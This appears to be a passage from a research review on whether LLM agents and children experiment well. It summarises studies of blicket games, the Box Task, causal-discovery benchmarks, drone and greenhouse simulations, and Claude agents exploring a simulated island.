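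In the table, "stopped at the change" means that the machine never lit again after the light that triggered the change.

| New rule | Agent | Right overall | Stopped at the change | Right when the machine lit again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | Plain | 96 of 110 | 12 | 79 of 81 |
| C alone | Graph | 85 of 110 | 24 | 74 of 75 |
| C alone | Graph and monitors | 98 of 110 | 10 | 94 of 96 |
| C, D and E together | Plain | 35 of 50 | 7 | 22 of 30 |
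| C, D and E together | Graph | 34 of 50 | 14 | 31 of 33 |
| C, D and E together | Graph and monitors | 45 of 50 | 3 | 41 of 43 |

When the new rule was easy, the full scaffold solved only two more episodes than the plain agent. The significant difference the researchers report (p = 0.015) is between the full scaffold and the graph alone, which scored lowest of the three.

The full scaffold had a clearer advantage when the new rule required C, D and E together. The plain agent made eight errors after the machine lit again, and each time it named all five objects as blickets. With all five objects on the lit machine, removing A would have shown that A was unnecessary, and the graph's advice encouraged such comparisons. But when the researchers cut the limit from 75 steps to 50, the full scaffold solved 18 of 25 episodes and the plain agent solved 17.

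Scores also depended on when the rule changed. When the new rule was easy and the change came at the fifth light instead of the third, the plain agent got 50 out of 50 and the agent with the full scaffold got 42. But the plain agent had stopped before the change in 47 of its episodes, so it rarely had to deal with the new rule.

The researchers' main measure, in the last column, leaves out episodes that ended before or at the change. They adopted it after the first runs showed how many agents stopped there. They treat those agents as having seen no evidence of the change, but the measure counts only a lit result as evidence, and a dark result is evidence too. An agent that saw A and B fail and still answered "A AND B" would count as unlucky, not as having failed to revise its belief. The last column therefore includes only episodes in which the agent had already found something that worked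 under the new rule.

This also makes the monitors' effect hard to interpret. A monitor that looks for a broken rule can detect the change only after the agent has seen a failure. If the monitor kept agents from stopping at the change, some of the agents that stopped without it had probably seen a failure and ignored it. If the monitor wasn't the reason, something else in the scaffold must have kept the agents testing.

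When the new rule was the easy one, Sonnet 4.5 often found it without help. The rule changed in 93 of the plain agent's 110 episodes, and the agent found the new rule in 79 of those 93. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that current agents lack the capacity to revise their hypothesis space. However, the game may not require much revision, because the new rule was still an AND or OR rule. An agent could succeed by ignoring old results and starting again with the same list of possible rules.

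The scaffold did not reliably help with the order rule. In a run with four objects, agents with the full scaffold solved 30% of episodes and the plain agent solved 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The graph already included advice to vary the order of objects, and one of the monitors checked specifically for signs that order mattered.

Alderete and colleagues tested their own company's product. In *Deep Dive*, a post on Amigo's website, Khokhar (2025) calls context graphs "a proprietary architecture" for medical conversations, and Amigo's *System Components* describes dynamic behaviors as part of the same platform. The researchers also wrote the monitors by hand for the changes they were testing, and refined both the scaffold and the games over many runs. They acknowledge that the scaffold selects from assumptions people wrote in advance, and that they haven't shown an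 agent can come up with new ones.

### Is the problem in the model or the scaffold?

Alderete and colleagues argue that the right architecture can provide an ability that larger models alone do not. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found that scaffolds made little difference. They ran three models, including Sonnet 4.5, on tasks in eight scientific domains, such as identifying unknown ions in a simulated chemistry laboratory. The language models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model could explain, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, which differed in how the model called its tools. Neither scaffold monitored the agent for contradictions, so the results don't show whether such monitoring would help.

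The same researchers classified the steps in the agents' written reasoning. In 68% of the runs they examined, an agent got a result and continued without using it. In 26%, it revised a belief because a result had refuted it. Some runs may not have contained a refutation, so the 26% does not measure how often a refutation led to a revision. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) similarly found that an agent with only a planning scaffold moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence without ever explicitly updating a belief. Both studies could underestimate revision, because a model may revise a belief without writing that it has.

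An agent also needs to run tests that could contradict its assumptions. In the number game that Jhaveri and colleagues adapted from Wason, language models often proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. Prompting them to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Longer reasoning again did little to improve the choice of tests. When Qwen3-32B reasoned for longer, its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

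### Opening boxes without finding the rule

Unlike the blicket games, where the agent starts with the right kind of rule, the Box Task starts the learner with a wrong one. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses an earlier experiment in which 100 children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. Each box had its own colour and between one and five copies of a shape. Each key had a coloured tag with either a number or a shape on it.

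In a video, a teacher told the children to use keys that matched the colour of the box, and opened the red box with the red key. In fact, the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box. The red key worked because it had a 1 on it and the red box had one moon. Matching by colour failed for the other four boxes. Children could pick up a box to count its shapes, but 30 of them never did.

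A correct key also didn't always work on the first try. *Think outside the box*, an earlier analysis of the same data by Dolek, Radovanovic and colleagues, reports that half the children never failed with a correct key, while the others failed between 20% and 80% of the time.

Of the 100 children, 66 opened every box. All 100 then saw four new boxes on a tablet and chose a key for each. Only 15 consistently chose by number, while 30 chose by colour and 28 by shape. Of the 66 who had opened every box, 13 chose by number, so most had succeeded without learning the rule, which is a problem for many tests of experimenting.

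### Doubting the evidence before the idea

All but four children tried the same key in the same box on consecutive attempts, mostly after a failure. Retrying may be sensible if keys are not completely reliable, but otherwise it is pointless.

Suppose a learner gives the colour rule a probability *p*, and believes that a correct key works with probability *r*. If the colour rule is wrong, the colour-matched key will certainly fail. After *k* failures in a row, the probability of the colour rule is

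*p*(1 − *r*)^*k* / (*p*(1 − *r*)^*k* + 1 − *p*)

The table shows what happens to a learner who starts out 80% sure of the colour rule.

| How often the learner thinks a correct key works | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% of the time | 44% | 14% | 3% |
| Half the time | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The same failure therefore leads one learner to reject the rule and another only to doubt it. A learner who trusts the keys too much may reject the true rule after one failed attempt, while one who trusts them too little will waste time on a wrong rule.

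Dolek and colleagues also modelled how a learner comes to look for a new idea. Their model includes an "other" hypothesis that none of the current ideas is true. Each failure makes "other" more probable, which leads the model to generate new ideas. The learner can then notice that its list of ideas is inadequate before it knows what is missing.

In the newer model by Qin and colleagues, the learner considers a few hypotheses at a time and chooses the attempt with the highest expected information gain. The learner can doubt the keys, and it can invent new combinations of keys and boxes that fit its successes so far. When fitted to the number of boxes each child had opened after each attempt, the model did much better with both abilities than with either alone. Without the ability to invent combinations, the model always finished with the number rule, whereas the full version did so in about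 20% of simulations.

This model explains how children could keep trying keys that fail and then open the boxes by combining separate successes. It doesn't explain where the number rule comes from, because the researchers included that rule in the model's initial list and gave it a probability of 2%.

### Language models and the Box Task

Qin and colleagues also built versions in which a language model proposes each hypothesis as a short program that predicts whether a given key opens a given box. The model revises the program as results come in. The researchers use these versions to see what form invented hypotheses might take, and don't offer them as models of children's minds.

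In one example with unreliable keys and hidden shapes, GPT-5.2 tried a colour match and then a shape match, and both failed. It picked up four boxes to count their shapes, tried another colour match, which also failed, and picked up the last box. It then proposed the number rule and tried the correct key, marked 2, on the box with two clouds, but the key failed.

GPT-5.2 kept the number rule. It tried the red key on the red box and then retried the 2 on the two-cloud box, and both worked. The first success was weak evidence because the colour rule predicted it too, and the retry was a much better test.

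Other runs opened every box with a patched-together rule. One of GPT-5.2's final programs matched keys to boxes by number if the key had a number and by colour if it didn't. This opens all five boxes, since the correct keys all have numbers, but it wrongly predicts that the purple key with an arrow will open the purple box. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the true rule, even when the researchers described every box in full and made the keys reliable.

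The language models always began with the colour rule, as the teacher had instructed, whereas 21 of the children tried something else first. The models' later ideas were mostly simple matches of colour, shape or number. Qin and colleagues never saw a model propose that the rule changes after ten attempts, the kind of hypothesis that the changing blicket machine requires. The original Box Task was published in 2024, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it.

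### When one failure is enough

Whether an agent should abandon an idea after one failure depends on how reliable the evidence is. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), players learn whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words. At certain points, all the correct answers reverse. After one familiar answer fails, a player who understands this can reverse the other three without testing them.

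*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) used a similar idea to test agents with several groups of interchangeable software tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without notice. The main score was the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14, mostly because it called other groups alongside the right one. It still completed between 69% and 100% of its turns, depending on the sequence of changes.

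Prompting the models to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models improved little. This was a good strategy because a tool from the wrong group always failed and a tool from the right group didn't fail by chance. Ye leaves a version with unreliable tools to future work.

The same instruction would be a mistake on the blicket machine that works 70% of the time, because the right pair fails to light it on 30% of tests. Alderete and colleagues gave each agent 30 episodes with this machine. The plain agent and the graph agent both solved 77%, and the full scaffold solved 73%. The monitor for chance went off in 77% of the full scaffold's episodes, with a suggestion to measure how often the machine lit, but this didn't improve the score.

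An agent could do better by repeating a test whenever the machine stays dark. This machine lights only when both blickets are on it, so a single light proves that both are there, but it sometimes stays dark even with the right pair. If tests are independent, that will happen three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. An agent could put all five objects on, wait for a light, and then remove them one at a time, repeating each test that gave no light. It would not need to know in advance that the machine was unreliable, but it would have to consider that possibility before discarding the right pair.

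## Do agents run controlled comparisons when tests are costly and results noisy?

In a blicket game, repeating a doubtful test takes only one more move, and putting one object on the machine doesn't move the others. But in most experiments, each test uses up money or material, results vary by chance, and changing one thing often changes others.

### When changing one thing is not enough

Suppose a gardener finds that her plants droop more when she turns up the greenhouse heater. Warm air dries the soil, and dry soil makes leaves droop. The three variables are the heater setting (A), soil dryness (B) and drooping (Y). Say each step on the heater raises dryness by 2 units, and each unit of dryness raises drooping by 3 points.

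If she turns the heater up one step and leaves everything else alone, drooping rises by 2 × 3 = 6 points. The heater caused the increase, but she can't tell whether heat harms the leaves directly or only by drying the soil. To find out, she has to water more at the higher setting so that the soil is equally moist at both. Drooping then stays the same, so heat has no direct effect.

In the usual notation, do(A = 1) means that an experimenter sets A to 1, and E[Y] is the average of Y:

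total effect of A = E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)] = 6

direct effect of A = E[Y | do(A = 1, B = 0)] − E[Y | do(A = 0, B = 0)] = 0

A total effect can also hide a direct one. If each step up on the heater directly perked the leaves up by 6 points but also dried the soil enough to make them droop by 6, the gardener would see no change when she turned up the heat.

She needs the total effect to decide whether to turn the heater down, but she has to know whether heat also acts directly to tell if extra watering would let her keep the heat on.

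She only has to hold fixed the things that the heater changes and that in turn affect drooping. Some plants get more light than others, but if she assigns plants to the two settings at random, such differences will tend to average out. Keeping the light equal would still make the results less noisy.

### Buying evidence about nameless variables

Liu and colleagues built Causal Discovery Bench around the difference between direct and total effects. An agent sees a list of variables and a noisy outcome. Some variables affect the outcome directly, some only through other variables, and some not at all. The agent has to name the direct causes and estimate how strong each one is. The variables have random strings for names, so the agent can't guess the answer from background knowledge.

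The agent has a fixed budget to spend on observations and experiments. Observing a sample of cases as they are uses little of the budget. An experiment uses more per case, but lets the agent set one or more variables to certain values in half the sample and to other values in the other half. In a controlled comparison, the agent changes only one variable between the halves and holds the rest at the same values in both.

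It also has to decide how many cases to buy. If the outcome varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of two groups of *n* cases varies with a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ has to be about 2.8 times as large as that. Solving for *n* gives the rule that the researchers used:

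*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ²

An effect half as large therefore takes four times as many cases to detect. Letting the other causes vary raises σ, so the comparison needs more cases for the same precision.

The researchers normally gave agents five times the budget needed for a sensible strategy, which screens the variables by observation and then runs one controlled comparison on each plausible candidate. This was enough for an agent with a good plan. A simple program that ran a controlled comparison on every candidate found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials on the normal budget, and in 60 of 300 on a fifth of it.

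### Where the agents went wrong

The researchers ran 3,802 episodes with 13 models from five companies, and studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 most closely. They first gave Sonnet evidence that somebody else had collected. When that evidence came from experiments that varied each candidate cause while holding the others fixed, Sonnet named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. When the experiments left the other variables free, and so measured total effects, it was right in 9 of 15 cases with the same amount of data.

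Sonnet could evidently draw the right conclusion from good evidence, but it was worse at noticing when results were inconclusive. It could have bought more data in either version. With only 15 cases, the difference of five could also be due to chance.

Designing the right experiment was harder. In another 15 episodes, the researchers showed Sonnet which variables affected which and asked only how strong the effects were, but it ran no controlled comparisons.

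Across all the models, Liu and colleagues traced each error to the first of four steps that the agent had failed to complete:

1. Designing an experiment that isolates a variable's effect.
2. Covering every candidate.
3. Buying enough cases.
4. Resolving the evidence when results conflict.

The researchers found that 94.5% of the errors arose before the last step. This figure may overstate how well the agents reasoned. An agent that never tested a variable had no result to misread, so any weakness in its reasoning about that variable stays hidden. The researchers also counted only experiments as tests, so if an agent studied a variable by observation alone and got it wrong, they recorded the variable as never tested.

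The kind of error depended on whether some variables acted through others, as the heater acted through the soil. When none did, only 1% of errors came from failing to hold other variables fixed, and most involved variables that the agent had never tested. When some did, 44% of errors came from comparisons without adequate control. With more variables, Sonnet mainly left more of them unsettled, with the average rising from 4.6 with six variables to 8.5 with 18. Among the variables it did settle, it recognized about the same share of the real causes.

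Six models also played the same 15 cases. Two ran about ten controlled comparisons per episode, and the other four ran at most one. A company's more expensive models were not always better. On a harder set of problems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named exactly the right causes only 36% of the time, while the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 91% of the time. However, each model had its own 11 cases, which may not have been equally hard.

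### More money did not buy better tests

A larger budget might be expected to help an agent that tests too little. The researchers increased it up to 125 times, with these results:

| | Smallest budget | 125 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with exactly the right causes | 17% | 78% |
| Episodes with a controlled comparison | 0% | 15% |
| Errors on variables the agent never tested | 90% | 0% |
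| Errors from tests that didn't hold the others fixed | 6% | 81% |

The agents tested more variables but rarely ran controlled comparisons. They could still succeed because a simple test of one variable gives the right answer whenever that variable doesn't act through another. The last column of errors is based on only 16 mistakes.

Agents with four basic statistical tools were more accurate on the smallest budget than agents without tools were on the largest. They achieved this mostly by analysing observations that used little of the budget, and still ran almost no controlled comparisons. This method was legitimate here because every relevant variable was visible and an agent could adjust for the others statistically. It would fail if an unseen variable affected both a candidate cause and the outcome. A second set of tools, for checking proposed causal structures, made no difference because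 agents seldom had a well-supported structure to check.

### Two changes that did

Two changes got the agents to hold other variables fixed. One was a cap on how many cases an agent could buy at once. It raised the share of episodes with a controlled comparison from 22% to 73%, and the share in which the agent identified exactly the right causes from 21% to 64%. Accuracy was highest with a cap of seven cases, close to the 6.58 given by the sample-size rule. With a tight cap, it no longer mattered which of three prompts the agent had received.

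Liu and colleagues explain that the cap set a sensible sample size, which the agents had failed to do themselves. It may also have kept them from spending too much on a few large experiments, leaving more for separate tests of each variable. Because the cap changed both the number of cases per test and how the agents designed the tests, the rise in accuracy can't be credited to controlled comparisons alone.

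The other change added a five-step procedure to the prompt, which spelled out the comparison to make. With it, three models that had never run a controlled comparison ran 2.7 to 4.5 per episode. They named exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of episodes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled comparisons without being told to, scored 100%.

The researchers conclude that "the behavior is installable; the capability is not", but their figures only partly support this. Like GPT-6 Astra, two other models ran controlled comparisons without instructions, but they scored 60% and 53%, lower than two of the three coached models. GPT-6 Astra must have done something else well besides holding variables fixed.

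The coached models probably fell short because a controlled comparison settles only one candidate. An agent still has to test every plausible candidate, collect enough cases for each comparison and deal with conflicting results. The coached models ran fewer than five controlled comparisons per episode, so they may well have left some candidates untested.

The schoolchildren in Chen and Klahr's study also learned to vary one thing at a time when someone explained how, but not when they only answered questions about their tests.

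Varying one thing at a time doesn't always require the fewest tests. If exactly one of eight switches controls a lamp, flipping them singly could take seven tests, whereas flipping half of the remaining candidates each time always takes three. *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making* (Bramley, Jones et al., 2022) suggests that children who don't control variables may sometimes be making a sensible choice. Flipping half at a time works less well when several variables matter at once, as they can in Causal Discovery Bench, because their effects may add up or cancel out.

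### Working out a formula

If agents mostly lack good evidence, teaching them to collect it should solve much of the problem. Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* with seven older models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each agent chose values for three to five variables, saw the resulting number, and had to work out the hidden formula, such as A + B/C. There were 174 formulas, and the results had no noise.

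An analysis of the tests that three of the models chose found that, without guidance, only 21.6% of steps changed exactly one variable. The rest changed several variables or repeated an earlier test. Repeating a test was pointless because the same values always gave the same result. Guidance to change one variable at a time raised the figure to 91.6%.

The guidance also included advice on interpreting results and a checker that told the agent whether its formula was right, with up to three rounds of testing. The table shows how often three of the models found the formula without worked examples to copy. The researchers also gave the models ready-made tests that changed one variable at a time.

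| Model | No guidance | Checker only | Full guidance | Ready-made tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.6% | 13.2% | 24.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.3% | 8.6% | 20.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 16.7% |

Full guidance helped Llama and Qwen considerably, but GPT-4o gained no more from it than from the checker alone. Even with worked examples, no model given ready-made tests found more than 26% of the formulas. Unlike Sonnet 4.6, these models usually failed even when they had good evidence.

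Part of the reason is that the formulas are harder to infer than the effects in Causal Discovery Bench, where raising a variable by one unit has the same average direct effect whatever the other variables are. In a formula such as A + B/C, the effect of raising B depends on C, so an agent has to test B at several values of C and then work out how the two combine. The models often noticed that one number rose when another did, but not by how much. They also went back to ideas they had already proposed, which Qwen2.5 32B did in 44% of runs without guidance or worked examples.

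### Evidence that agents collect and do not use

In realistic scientific work, too, agents sometimes fail after they have the evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues recorded more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks had a clear series of steps, such as setting up a molecular simulation, while others required investigation. To identify the ions in the chemistry laboratory, for instance, the agent could add reagents, heat samples or watch for colour changes, but it had only a limited amount of each sample.

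The agents did well on many of the step-by-step tasks, but in the hardest versions of the chemistry task, with 15 or more possible ions, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%. In 53% of the analysed runs, and 63% of those on tasks that required investigation, an agent stated a hypothesis but never designed a test for it. Agents ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7% of runs.

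These results agree with Causal Discovery Bench that agents often settle on an answer without testing it. But the same agents left results unused in 68% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents reason well once they have the evidence. The two findings are based on different measures. A long run counts towards the 68% even if the agent ignored only one minor result. Agents ignored results most often in the step-by-step tasks (82%), where doing so may often have been harmless, but they also did so in 60% of the runs that required investigation.

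Ríos-García and colleagues also tried starting agents partway through a successful run, with the earlier actions and results in their history. In some step-by-step tasks, one or two good steps improved the agents' chances of success. In the investigations, their chances improved only when they started one or two steps from the end. A promising first experiment was therefore not enough, because the agent had to keep choosing well afterwards.

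Agents also fail because they stop too soon. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented on a crystal and then predicted the resonance frequency of another crystal that obeyed the same hidden equations. Both successful and failed runs left about half the permitted experiments unused. In failed runs, the agent's final theory usually conflicted with data it had already collected. Reminding GPT-5 mini to check its theory against the data raised its success rate on the four-variable problems from 48% to 60%, or about six more problems out of 50.

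Those agents could have run more tests and had evidence against their answers, so designing experiments was not their only problem. When the researchers instead gave GPT-5 mini a well-chosen series of experiments, it predicted the frequency correctly 90% of the time but got worse at identifying which properties affected which. Observation alone had a similar effect on GPT-5.2 in the six-variable problems. Its predictions were right 92% of the time, compared with 80% when it could also experiment, but it identified the causal links less accurately, scoring 0.47 rather than 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

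### Noise can make good tests look useless

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 models to design drones that would survive a mission. An agent could test up to 200 drones, in at most ten batches, before submitting a final design. In some scenarios, the agent could inspect only the drones that came back. Many of these had damaged antennas, which tempted agents to strengthen the antenna. This was the wrong response because a working antenna revealed the drone to the enemy.

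The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a survival rate of 68%, while the best possible designs would have reached between 78% and 85%. Three AI judges gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. The researchers conclude that the agents that did well succeeded mostly by trial and error.

In about 10% of sessions in the antenna scenarios, an agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a design with a stronger one. Noisy results may partly explain this. Suppose an agent splits 200 drones equally into ten batches of 20. If the true survival rate is 70%, chance will often move a batch's result up or down by 10 percentage points. A good design can therefore easily look worse than a mediocre one, and to be sure which is better, the agent has to use more of its drones to repeat the comparison.

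### The newest models isolate causes, but struggle with combinations

The strongest recent models are better at testing one cause at a time. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls, and the agent could run 15 experiments, each on 400 units, before recommending a repair. *ACED* assigned the controls' roles at random so that knowing about real greenhouses wouldn't reveal the answer.

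Each experiment used 400 units, so the results were much less noisy than those from a small batch of drones. Here the agent needed the total effect of a control, because a repair could work indirectly through other parts of the system. It could therefore change one control and let the rest of the system respond.

The table shows results for some of the models on 54 systems. A repair counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best improvement the researchers' search program found.

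| Model | Tested a relevant control by itself | Also tested it in the right direction | Ran a working repair | Recommended a working repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 43% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 13% | 2% | 0% |

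Most open-weight models tested a relevant control by itself in fewer than half of the systems, which fits the results from Causal Discovery Bench. The GPT-6 models did so in more than 90%, so the best agents now usually isolate a cause. They struggled afterwards to find the right dose or a second control that the repair also needed.

Agents of all kinds recommended a working repair 95% of the time once they had tried it. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that finding good evidence is harder than using it. Results from a companion set of questions, which specified the effect or probability to work out, also support this view. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of those questions correctly, but it hardly ever repaired a system when it had to decide for itself what to test.

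Agents had trouble with two kinds of systems with more than one cause. In the first kind, two controls had their effect mainly in combination, much like blickets under an AND rule, so testing each alone revealed little. GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of these systems, while Opus 5.5, which the researchers ran on a larger set, repaired 3%. In the second, two independent faults each caused part of the loss, and no model repaired more than 6%. After fixing one fault, an agent sees the output improve and has to realize that something else is still wrong.

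Some failures involved memory. At each turn, the agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, though they could run code on the stored data. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra its full history, the share of systems it both repaired and explained correctly rose from 41% to 56%.

A simple program did almost as well as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. The program measured each system once, ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the output, and then tested them. Its repairs worked in about 51% of the systems, compared with an average of 53% for Astra over three runs, although the program had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. It couldn't repair the systems with two independent faults either.

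## Do agents experiment when no one sets them a task?

In most machine studies so far, researchers told the agent what to find out. It had to name the blickets, list the causes or repair the greenhouse. Children don't need to be told what to investigate. When Schulz and Bonawitz left preschoolers with two toys, the children went back to the one they couldn't yet explain.

Whether agents experiment without being set a task bears on whether they genuinely experiment. A hired technician can run excellent experiments without caring how they turn out. So assigned tasks can show whether an agent runs good tests, but not whether it would ever start one on its own.

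Older children also explore larger settings without being asked. In a study by Lidayan and colleagues, 26 children aged eight and over played Crafter with no stated aim and no visible score. The reinforcement learning agents needed over 100 times as many moves to get as far as the human players. Children who talked to themselves about goals more often ("I need meat!") achieved more per game, although this result comes from only ten children. Three-quarters of the children had played Minecraft, so they had some idea of what a player is supposed to do.

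Reinforcement learning researchers had to give agents a motive to experiment without a task. *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018), for example, starts from the fact that infants play without any external reward, and builds curiosity into a neural network that learns to predict the effects of its actions. Language model agents usually have no built-in reward for curiosity while they run, so it is less obvious what they will do without a task.

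### Early attempts to leave agents alone

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each with the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want". The agents invented projects in seven runs, studied their own thinking in four, and philosophized about their own nature in seven. GPT-5 and o3 always invented projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophized.

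These agents could only keep notes and message a human operator, so they had little to experiment with. An o3 agent wrote a simulation it could not run. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would begin its next turn by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first and recorded that the prediction had failed.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a folder of real files and had it set its own tasks. It didn't look through the files unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. Most of its tasks were stock programming exercises, such as writing a calculator or a password generator.

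### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding assistant Claude Code, in control of a body on a simulated island. The island had platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read the position of everything as text and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things.

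Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours alone there. Every hour, the software put the objects back and wiped the agent's conversation, so the agent kept only the files it had written. The first message was "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic reply told it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

The agents stacked towers, climbed, made pictures out of cubes, and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire. They also developed different habits despite identical starts. Agent 12 spent most of its time making pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never stepped onto a raised platform.

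Cloos and colleagues use "experiment" for an episode in which an agent states a hypothesis, tests it systematically and records a discovery. The best evidence comes from individual episodes, because their timelines of the agents' activities can't show how often this happened. The AI model that labelled the transcripts also had to label some techniques, such as jumping onto platforms, as "experiment".

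### The thrown block

Agent 1 had found that a block thrown straight up from a standing position peaked at a height of 19.55. In its sixth hour, it threw one while jumping and expected a peak of about 26, but the block reached 32.24.

To check whether it had misjudged the jump, the agent first jumped with the block in hand and measured how high both went. This corrected a figure in its notes but didn't explain the extra height. The agent then proposed that the block gains some of the body's upward speed. If so, a throw made on the way down should not go as high, and the agent wrote down this prediction before trying it.

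| Throw, straight up at full speed | Highest point |
|---|---|
| Standing | 19.55 |
| During a jump, while rising | 32.24 |
| During a jump, while falling | 16.27 |

This was a well-chosen test because the two jumps differed only in the timing of the throw. If jumping helped only by releasing the block from higher up, a throw on the way down would also beat the standing throw. It fell short, which is consistent with the agent's hypothesis but not with the simpler explanation.

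The agent was right. With *s* as the throwing speed, the island's code sets the block's velocity to

velocity of block = *s* × (direction of throw) + 6 × (straight up) + 0.35 × (velocity of body)

The researchers hadn't known about the last term, which an AI coding assistant had added while writing the simulator, so the agent found out something they couldn't have told it. Real objects also keep the speed of whoever throws them, so the agent didn't need to invent the idea, only to discover whether it was true on the island.

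In the next hour, the agent varied the delay between jumping and throwing, and found that earlier throws went higher. It then used the finding on a raised platform, where it predicted a peak of about 54 and measured 62. This one episode shows all five marks of experimenting, from choosing a test that addressed a puzzle to using the result later.

The measurements were rough. The rising and falling throws were single trials, and when the agent later repeated the rising throw with the same delay, it got 30.19, about two units lower than the first time. The gap between the standing and falling throws was only a little over three units. The agent also called a delay of 0.10 seconds "OPTIMAL", though it had not tried a shorter one.

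Cloos and colleagues chose this episode because it was a good one, but they also looked for the same discovery elsewhere. They counted an agent only if it had explained the effect and run a test that ruled out release height. Six of the 13 Opus agents qualified. None of the agents built on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did, but those ran for only ten hours. Only three Opus agents had made the discovery by that point, and the difference between the Opus agents and the smaller models at ten hours could be due to chance.

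Agent 10 gave another example when it tried to juggle two blocks. Its program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. Although nobody had asked it to check, the agent noticed that this was impossible, since a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down. It worked out that it had been grabbing each block again just after letting go. It withdrew its record, added a delay that proved too short, lengthened it, and then managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

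### Did the agents learn anything?

An agent can write "huge finding confirmed" without having learned anything, so Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four new goals and an hour for each. The researchers compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 new ones that used the same model but started with blank notes.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
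| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | about the same | about the same |

The twelve cubes make only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered this.

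Some of their advantage could have come from knowing the controls, since a new agent spends part of its hour learning how to place a block. To find out what the notes contributed, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's notes. They then ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal.

| Agent | Deleted from its notes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock makes cubes | Built two five-block towers instead of six |
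| 1 | Throwing during a jump sends a block higher | Took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire |
| 7 | Placing blocks is unreliable, so throw them into a stack (false) | Built taller towers |

Agent 2's scores on the other three goals stayed the same, so the deletion hadn't simply confused it. Agent 1 got more objects onto the Spire after losing its throwing technique, apparently because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable. These results are strong evidence that the agents had learned specific facts they could use, though the researchers tested only three agents this way and chose them deliberately.

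The deletions don't show whether an agent learned a fact by running an experiment or by simply noticing it. One of the new agents did both. It built two towers, said this was the maximum possible, and kept exploring after it received the automatic message to continue. It then noticed an extra cube near the rock, threw the rock to see whether the impact would make more, and ended up with at least five towers.

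The study also has no group that spent 30 hours practising assigned tasks, so it shows that agents can learn from tasks they choose themselves, but not that they learn more from these than from assigned ones.

### Mistakes that the agents wrote down

Agent 12's own notes kept it from ever climbing anything. It had recorded as "verified" that jumping lifts the body by only about two centimetres, and it later advised itself not to waste time trying to climb. Other agents routinely jumped onto platforms, so the note was wrong, but it discouraged Agent 12 from running the test that would have shown this.

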